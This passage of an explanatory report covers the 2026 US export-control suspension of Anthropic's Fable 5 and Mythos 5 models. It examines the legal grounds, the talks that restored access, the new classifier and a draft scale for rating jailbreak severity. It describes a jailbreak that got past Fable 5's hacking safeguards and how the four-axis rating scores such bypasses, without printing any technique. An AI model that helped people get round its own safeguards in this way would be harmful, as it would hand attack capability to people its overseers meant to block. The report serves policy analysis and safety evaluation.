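None of the officials these accounts place in the discussions on 11 and 12 June worked at CAISI, although it was the most natural point of contact because it already had a testing agreement with Anthropic.

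## Whether export-control law gave the government this power

The Commerce Department could act within hours because export-control law lets it skip most of the steps that normally come before a government order. The law clearly applies when a company sends a controlled technology abroad, but it probably doesn't apply when a company answers a foreigner's questions from a server in the United States, which is how people outside Anthropic used Fable 5. No court is known to have ruled on this.

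### How the letter took effect

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the department power over "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which set out the items, destinations and uses that require a licence. Exporters can read these rules in advance, but an is-informed letter adds a requirement for one company, which must obey it immediately.

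The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to announce a new rule, invite comments and defend the result in court. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export controls from that act's provisions on public notice, hearings and judicial review. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has fairly regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued broader public rules. Secrecy and speed make sense for those restrictions because a buyer with months of warning could stockpile.

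Lutnick gave two legal grounds in the June letter, and both have gaps.

One possible source of this power is a section of the 2018 export-control act on emerging technologies essential to national security. The U.S. Code allows interim controls on these technologies, including "by informing a person that a license is required", which describes an is-informed letter. But the controls are for technologies the government has identified through a process that must include a public comment period. The export-control act itself sets that requirement, so the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove it. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick from two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, asked whether the department had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass it. The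 government could reply that interim controls would be useless if they had to wait for public comments.

The other ground is a rule on military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The government could argue that a Russian military hacker might open an account from anywhere, and that Anthropic had no reliable way to recognise him. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

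The rule also requires officials to presume that they will refuse a licence. As worded, that presumption would have applied equally to a Canadian hospital that wanted to use Fable 5 and to a Russian spy agency.

### What counts as a deemed export

Even if both grounds were sound, BIS could require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. The U.S. Code defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing "technology or source code" to a foreign person inside it, which is called a deemed export. The deemed-export rule is aimed at technical knowledge, so a foreign engineer in Ohio may be free to operate a controlled machine but need a licence to read its blueprints.

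Even this narrower rule can disrupt American companies that employ many foreigners. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, recalled in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that the Biden administration had generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule for that reason. Lutnick's letter expressly included deemed exports.

The central issue is whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives the model's technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the order might control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model.

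### Control of the weights

The government's case is strongest for the weights, because handing them to a foreigner looks much like handing over blueprints. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

The government had also controlled weights before, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added those of certain models to the control list in January 2025. That May, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Lawyers describe the rule's current status differently, with Rozenshtein calling it rescinded and Mayer Brown referring to a policy of not enforcing it. Lutnick did not rely on the rule in June.

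This control would not have switched off Fable 5, because users never receive the weights. A licence requirement would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein points out that this could have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, as saying the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If it didn't, Anthropic could have kept both models online for everyone and restricted only who handled the weights. But Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, so testing this interpretation would have been a big risk for the company's executives.

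### Control of dangerous outputs

A model's answers reach the user, and some contain technical knowledge. The U.S. Code defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". If Fable 5 wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, and a user in another country received them, Anthropic would arguably have exported technology. This argument does not depend on whether using a model counts as receiving it.

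However, it would cover only a small share of what Fable 5 produced. Most users wanted help with ordinary programming or writing, and the answers they received contained nothing that export controls cover. The letter also imposed its licence requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning individual answers or identifying the controlled items those answers might help someone build.

The government could defend a complete ban as a precaution if nobody could reliably separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones. Whether that was true depended on how well Anthropic's classifiers worked, which the two sides had been arguing about on 12 June. Harvard Law Review adds the legal objection that the dangerous answers did not yet exist when Lutnick signed the letter, and BIS has said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

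### Control of any use

To justify the actual shutdown, the government needs the broadest theory, that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export even if the answers are harmless. Its best argument is that a foreign company could train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, and acquire much of the capability without obtaining the weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this.

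The argument also fits the purpose of export controls. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's case that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as a frontier model. It seems odd to bar an American company from sending a hacking program to a hostile intelligence service but allow it to let that service run the program remotely.

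But BIS's past statements contradict this theory. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as the provider did not transfer technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers.

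The regulations also contain a close parallel to distillation. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. An engineer can often work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the deemed-export rule covers source code and excludes object code. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release, since the possibility of laborious reverse engineering doesn't make object code one.

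In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this authority. It is suggestive but weak evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and only the House had passed this one.

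The advisory opinions are harder for the government to explain away. An agency can change its interpretation of a law, and BIS could say it wrote the opinions with ordinary business software in mind, long before any program could find and exploit software flaws by itself. But the letter contained no such explanation. As written, the broad theory might also cover many other cloud services, such as the security tools companies use to find flaws in their own software.

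Another possible defence for Anthropic was the regulations' exemption for software that a company has published widely, which Harvard Law Review calls a "plausible out". The exemption seems a poor fit, since Anthropic had never given the public copies of either model.

### The free-speech objection

The US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, has limited export controls before. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad, and the programmer Daniel Bernstein challenged this in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites the encryption cases for the principle that "code is speech". It argues that controls on AI models raise the same concern, particularly when officials impose them without clear standards.

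The Bernstein precedent is less helpful to Anthropic than the slogan suggests. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that a district court sided with Bernstein, but the appeals court declined to treat object code as speech because it instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think courts would view model weights the same way, since nobody communicates ideas by exchanging trillions of numbers. Text people produce with a model is more likely to count as protected speech.

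Mark and Scher regard a limit on API access as a licensing system for speech. Courts accept such systems if the law provides four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June order was weak on all four. It set no standard that Anthropic could meet and no deadline for a decision, and the law it relied on exempts such orders from ordinary judicial review. The presumption of denial put the burden on the applicant.

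The government would answer that the order concerned what the models could do, regardless of what anyone wanted to express with them. If a court agreed that the restriction was content-neutral, the safeguards would be unnecessary and the government would face a less demanding test. Courts have often accepted this reasoning for software. In 2008, a district court allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software to proceed, despite his argument that code is speech.

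Judges also give national security heavy weight. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful skills such as resolving conflicts, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The government would therefore have little trouble showing that it had a strong reason to prevent cyberattacks. It would have more trouble defending the breadth of the order, which stopped a French novelist from using Fable 5 to edit a chapter. The order also stopped Americans from using the model, although officials could say this happened because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

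A claim of retaliation would rest on different evidence, because the government may not punish a company for its opinions even with a power it lawfully holds. EFF thought the export controls might be another attempt to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Amazon's warning gave officials a reason to act that was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute.

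Anthropic won against the Pentagon on similar grounds, but that ruling did not cover the export order. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge, Rita Lin, had told the government in July that its position seemed "at odds to me with the First Amendment".

### Other laws the government might have used

The Treasury administers sanctions under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That statute suits hosted models better in one respect, because it covers transactions with foreigners as well as exports. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already include certain cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of the statute against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Sanctions law also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

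Harvard Law Review also considers a 2019 executive order on communications technology and finds it an even worse fit. The government designed the order to keep dangerous foreign products out of the United States, but Fable 5 was an American product that foreigners wanted to use.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to use export controls. BIS has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it has not yet classified. Under that category, BIS could publish a description of the capabilities that concern it and apply the same licence requirement to every developer. This would take longer than sending a letter, but OpenAI and Google would know in advance whether their models were covered. It would not settle whether remote use is an export.

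### Who could go to court

Anthropic could apply for a licence, ask the department to withdraw the letter, or sue. The first two options left the decision with the officials who had imposed the requirement.

Export-control law has long made it difficult to sue the government. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, described licensing decisions under an earlier export-control act as "final and unreviewable". It later recommended that Congress repeal the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress included a similar exemption in the 2018 act. A company can still try to argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. It cannot use the ordinary claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence, which would have been the natural way to challenge a disputed finding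 about a jailbreak.

The known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". According to The Next Web (2026), Legion wanted the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also cited the protection for informational materials.

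A week later, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls (MLex, 2026). No ruling in Legion's case is known. Courts normally don't decide disputes that have ended, but Legion could argue that the government might issue another letter at any time.

A full court decision might have taken months. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, Lin ruled against the supply chain label in late August, almost six months after the Pentagon applied it, although she had temporarily blocked it earlier in the case. Only a temporary injunction is likely to come quickly enough to matter when a model is offline, but judges are usually reluctant to grant one against a national security order before they have seen the evidence.

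The government therefore kept a power it never had to defend. At the House hearing in July, a member asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reports. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order has to take that threat seriously, even if its lawyers expect to win in court.

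### What is missing for an emergency

Is-informed letters work well for stopping a shipment of chips, where BIS knows the product and the buyer and has reason to distrust the buyer. A decision to withdraw a public AI model depends on how dangerous the model is, and export-control law contains no standard for judging that. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible standards. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials would ask whether a model gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Under a capability-based standard, a dangerous ability would be enough to justify withdrawal, even if other models had it too.

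Anthropic's defence relied on the incremental-risk standard. That standard avoids pointless shutdowns, but to apply it officials need detailed, current knowledge of every comparable model. The capability-based standard is much easier to apply quickly, and it lets a government act before a dangerous ability has spread too far to be recalled, but it could cover almost every frontier model. Lutnick did not say in his letter which standard he had used.

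The letter did not contain a technical finding either, and it did not mention cybersecurity, so an engineer could not have told from it what to repair. The four House members asked for the test reports behind the decision, the names of the agencies and outside evaluators involved, and the results for other companies' models. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

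Anthropic also had no quick way under export-control law to appeal to anyone independent. The House members had to ask who in the administration could restore access and what would persuade that person.

The letter had no end date either. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. If officials had lost interest or found the requirement useful for other reasons, both models could have stayed under export control indefinitely without anyone having to show that they were still dangerous.

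## 13 June to 1 July 2026: how access was restored and how serious the jailbreak was

The Commerce Department withdrew its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June 2026, 18 days after imposing them. For the first few days, Anthropic kept arguing that Amazon's researchers had found only a minor bypass. That didn't persuade officials to restore access, so the company trained a new classifier to block the technique and promised the government earlier access to future models. The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor, but it doesn't fully resolve the government's broader concern that Fable 5's safeguards might fail again in a worse way.

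### Talks in Washington

Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took part, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫向Anthropic摊牌* (2026), a Chinese report relaying other media's coverage. Anthropic's staff said again that officials were exaggerating the danger.

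By 18 June, officials were telling reporters that Anthropic had to fix the weakness to release Fable 5 again, and that it should stop disputing how serious it was. The NSA had concluded that users could bypass the safeguards blocking access to the underlying model's skills in hacking, chemistry and biology. David Sacks was publicly arguing against the company. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes him as saying that "Anthropic prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

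Officials also wanted Anthropic to search all its frontier models for jailbreaks and report what it found. Wallstreetcn reported that CAISI and the NSA had both said they lacked the staff to track every possible jailbreak of every model on the market. The government, which had helped force a model offline over a jailbreak, would therefore depend on developers for evidence that might get their own products shut down.

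Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that the two sides were also developing a framework to assess the severity of security flaws in new models and guide possible government intervention. The benchmarks would include how far someone had bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities this exposed and the real-world consequences, according to a summary in Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and the White House move from standoff* (2026).

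Anthropic changed both its negotiator and its approach. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. Dario Amodei, who had argued with them by phone on 12 June, "took a hands-off role", which reduced the friction, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg in a report carried by Fortune (2026). Around 18 June, Anthropic executives sent Lutnick a proposal promising closer cooperation and faster repairs, according to gmt8press (2026), a minor news site. The company had a strong commercial reason to settle because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier.

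### Mythos 5 came back first

Lutnick had addressed the 12 June order to Amodei, but he addressed his next letter, on 26 June, to Brown. He wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the attached list named more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

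He did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had no hacking safeguards, returned first, although the dispute had been about a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic protected Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who could use it, and officials could check a list of organisations much more easily than they could judge a classifier.

The letter also resolved the nationality problem that had caused a restriction on foreigners to become a shutdown for everyone. Lutnick exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. A bank on the list, for example, could let its whole security team use Mythos 5 without checking anyone's nationality. Fable 5 had no such list, so officials could restore wide access only by dropping the nationality requirement.

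Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that a product reaches people who are not supposed to have it. He added that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate. He also kept the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

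### The end of the controls

Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. In a statement on X, he cited the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He also wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

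According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity. In the letter, quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

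On 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services. It planned to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Mythos 5 was available again to some American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for its other domestic and international partners.

Little more than three days passed between Amazon's discovery and the shutdown. Restoring access took more than 18 days, and for much of the first week the two sides were still arguing about whether Anthropic had anything to fix.

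The technical solution also left part of the legal problem unsolved. Lutnick had imposed the controls because foreign military intelligence services might use the models. A classifier that blocks a jailbreak makes Fable 5 less useful to a Russian military hacker but does not identify him, and Anthropic still could not verify users' nationality when access returned. If the risk of diversion had fallen enough by 30 June, presumably officials now trusted the safeguards, or trusted Anthropic to report trouble. The statements and letter extracts in the press do not specify which.

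### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. In a very small share of cases, it says, the model may still give information, but in too little detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, and someone who knows what the classifier looks for can try another approach.

Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a rate. Even a low rate can annoy a lot of programmers, because harmless requests far outnumber attempts at misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of every million coding requests are attempts at misuse, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would block 99 attempts at misuse and about 10,000 harmless requests.

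Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, that model could find the same flaws that Amazon had found with Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. A user whose request triggers the new classifier may therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless the older model's own safeguards prevent it. If Anthropic's reading of the evidence is right, the repair could hardly have reduced the danger from this technique, because there was little danger to begin with. The repair's main benefit may have been that it gave officials something they could test.

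Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government, which had acted because someone got past them. It doesn't contradict the NSA, however, since strong safeguards can still be bypassed. Anthropic gave no test results with its account of the assessment.

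### What Anthropic promised

In the same announcement, Anthropic set out its commitments in more detail than Lutnick had. When a new model materially advances abilities that matter for national security, Anthropic will give designated agencies "expanded early access" to the model and its safeguards to run their own tests before a broad release, and will assign technical staff to help them. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and provide its reports on attackers before publishing them. It will join the clearinghouse for software flaws that President Trump ordered on 2 June.

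Anthropic also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Some of this continued existing work, since Anthropic had been testing models with government partners for nearly two years.

The commitments contain few numbers. Anthropic did not specify how many weeks before a release the agencies would get a model, or how many hours after confirming a jailbreak it would call them, and promised only to investigate and notify "quickly". Such loose wording might have been enough between partners who trusted each other, but Lutnick had made continued access depend on Anthropic keeping the commitments, and he could presumably decide for himself whether it had. Anthropic would find it especially hard to prove it had kept its promise to "proactively detect and address security risks", because any jailbreak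 that an outsider found first could count as a failure.

None of the four commitments Anthropic published covers how to withdraw a model or restore one. If Amazon found another bypass in August, officials would probably hear of it sooner from Anthropic, but the two sides would still have no agreed rule for what to do next.

### What other models could already do

Anthropic tested whether other models could repeat the results in Amazon's report. Many less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities. These models included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

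More models could match the code showing how to exploit one flaw than could match the list of flaws, even though the code sounds more alarming. Every model Anthropic tried produced the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from October 2025. An attacker in June 2026 could therefore have got this result without using Fable 5 or jailbreaking it.

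These tests are good evidence about the specific results Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have produced with more time or harder code. Amazon's researchers had had Fable 5 for only two days when Andy Jassy raised the bypass with officials. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how many false alarms it produced. A model that finds a real flaw among 50 imaginary ones is much less useful than one that finds it straight away, because someone has to work out which flaw is real.

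Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the result "the model working as intended" for defence, and said people could use GPT-5.5 in the same way. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI-coding company Corridor, said the finding did not appear to involve the abilities "that made Mythos famous". Both quotations are from the June magazine article *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*. Stamos had spoken with the technical staff involved, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), so his opinion is useful additional evidence alongside that of Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen.

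More than 100 security experts and technology executives also signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. According to The Decoder's summary, they argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding software flaws but not uniquely good at it. Anthropic did not go that far. It says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, and claimed only that Amazon's technique had not exposed that ability. If Anthropic was right about Mythos 5, officials had reason to worry about any weakness in the safeguards, but the signatories' argument implies that the company had overstated the danger it was guarding against.

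### What the bypass implied about the safeguards

The government could be concerned about Fable 5 even if GPT-5.5 could produce the same results. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The government was concerned about what Fable 5 might do if its safeguards failed completely. On this view, even a bypass that yields something harmless is a warning, because a better version might reach the abilities that only Mythos has.

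Anthropic's answer relies on how it sets its classifiers. It sorts requests about hacking into four groups, which Anthropic described in a second post after the models returned:

- *Prohibited use*, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. Fable 5 should block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as breaking into a system to test its defences. Security professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 should block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
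- *Low-risk dual use*, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction.
- *Benign use*, such as debugging or installing security updates. Fable 5 should allow it, although it will block some of it by mistake.

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these its safety margin. A jailbreak that only gets these requests through has beaten a classifier without reaching anything Anthropic really wants to protect. The company put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this minor category, and said nobody had yet found a universal one.

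This explanation fits the flaws Amazon found better than it fits the exploit code. Anthropic lists "exploit development and weaponization" as high-risk dual use and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Read literally, these rules mean Fable 5 should not have written the demonstration, even though Haiku 4.5 could write it too. Defenders routinely write such code to prove that a flaw is real, which is presumably why Anthropic called the case borderline and the work routine. But an official reading Anthropic's list could fairly conclude that the technique had gone beyond the margin.

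Testers could have checked the government's worry directly by varying Amazon's technique and seeing whether any version produced something that weaker models could not. If a long search had found nothing, that would have been better evidence than either side had on 12 June, though it would not have proved the safeguards sound.

No search could have shown that Fable 5 was impossible to jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no developer could build such a model, and Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that rules which assume perfect control may be incompatible with having useful frontier models. On 18 June, officials had sounded as if they might insist on a model that was almost impossible to jailbreak. They lifted the controls with a classifier in place that stopped one technique almost every time. That was a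 reasonable compromise, but nobody published the standard behind it, so another developer cannot tell whether blocking the technique 95 per cent of the time would have been enough.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's second post included a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had developed with partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon, whose report had set off the shutdown, was working with Anthropic on a common framework, as were Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

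Whoever rates a jailbreak gives it points on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
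| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The rater scores capability gain first, from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the rater stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however widely known it is. Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards &amp; rates jailbreaks*, gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. Getting a model to reproduce a harmless database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

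Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same initial level. A secret, difficult technique that gives experts a powerful new attack on one vulnerability could score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes. A technique that scores 1 on every axis also totals 4. If the vulnerability were in the software that runs hospitals, most people would be more afraid of the first technique.

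Anthropic partly deals with this by letting the rater raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include an output serious enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The rater may also raise the level if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known weaknesses. A careful rater would raise the level in the hospital example, but the rules do not require it.

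### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic uses a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, and nothing else, to show how a rating depends on its date. Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021, let attackers run their own code on servers through a very common piece of logging software.

The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the capability gain would be large at that time. The breadth would be zero because the technique works on only one vulnerability. The other two scores would depend on how hard the jailbreak was to use and to obtain. The rater could then raise the level because the flaw was critical and companies everywhere relied on the software.

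Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same answer from the model provides no capability gain. The jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, even if the prompt is widely available online and works the first time.

This is a sensible way to judge what one jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, but the least cautious developer can lower the scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's models. If one company releases a powerful hacking model without safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in a rival's model soon adds nothing, and its rating falls to CJS-0. New jailbreaks would then be rated as trivial even though attackers were better equipped than before.

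The rule also makes Anthropic's position in the June dispute part of the scale. If the company's tests were right, Amazon's technique provided no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. A government concerned about what lies behind the safeguards would want to score what the technique might eventually unlock, but the draft provides little basis for that beyond the discretion to raise a level. The scale would still have been useful on 12 June, because it would have directed both sides to something they could test together, namely which other tools could do the same.

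### Who gives the score, and what follows from it

The draft does not specify who should score jailbreaks, and Anthropic did not propose an independent rater or a way to appeal. For Fable 5, Anthropic invited researchers to submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and reviews the submissions itself. A developer can thus score a jailbreak of its own product, even though a high score may drive away customers. It cannot lower the level after adding up the points, but it decides how many points to award. Capability gain leaves the most room for leniency, because a developer can usually find an existing tool that does something similar.

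It also did not propose a deadline for rating a jailbreak. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports day and night, which should shorten the time between a report and the start of an investigation. It promises to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" for the most severe jailbreaks, but only once it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the harm would have begun before the promise applied.

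The scale doesn't specify a level at which a model should be withdrawn. In the invented case of the office router, the researcher's prompt would score highly for capability gain, because no other public model could write the attack code, and for ease of use if it worked the first time. It would score little or nothing for breadth, and nothing for discoverability as long as she kept it secret. The head of security could give it a level that evening and defend that level to colleagues, rivals and officials, but would still have to decide whether a CJS-2 or CJS-3 meant blocking some requests, withdrawing the model or leaving it online while engineers trained a classifier. The scale also doesn't specify when the government should step in, although Politico reported in June that guiding intervention was one purpose of the joint framework.

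The scale also covers only hacking, while the NSA's worry about Fable 5 extended to chemistry and biology. In those fields, an attacker might need only one good answer, and there may be no scanner or patch to limit the damage.

Anthropic published an early draft of the scale in early July and asked academics, companies, civil society and governments to comment. There is no sign that it has revised the draft since, or that any government or other developer has adopted it.

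## June 2026 onwards: governments and users outside the United States

Anthropic and the US government negotiated the end of the June shutdown. Other governments had no part in the talks, although their agencies and companies had lost access to the same models. They raised the matter at the G7 summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, but left without an agreement on access. Their citizens got Fable 5 back on 1 July because the US government lifted the controls for everyone.

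### What foreign users lost

Anthropic added organisations to Project Glasswing in early June and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Canada's national cybersecurity agency was among those with access to Mythos Preview, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.

The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and some participants seem to have kept using the older preview. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that several companies still had access to it, and that two American companies, the network company Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos, confirmed this. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly lost its access. Three cases are too few to show that American participants generally fared better.

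It is unclear whether even ENISA gained access to Mythos. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give the agency access. Two weeks later, The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the European Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. The next day, Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) wrote in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos. If ENISA did gain access, it had very little time to use the model.

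At first, ordinary foreign customers were no worse off than Americans. Both had lost Fable 5 and could fall back on Opus 4.8. That changed on 26 June, when Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to selected American institutions. A bank on his list could use the model to search its systems for flaws. According to Rose and colleagues, no European bank had received Mythos even before the order.

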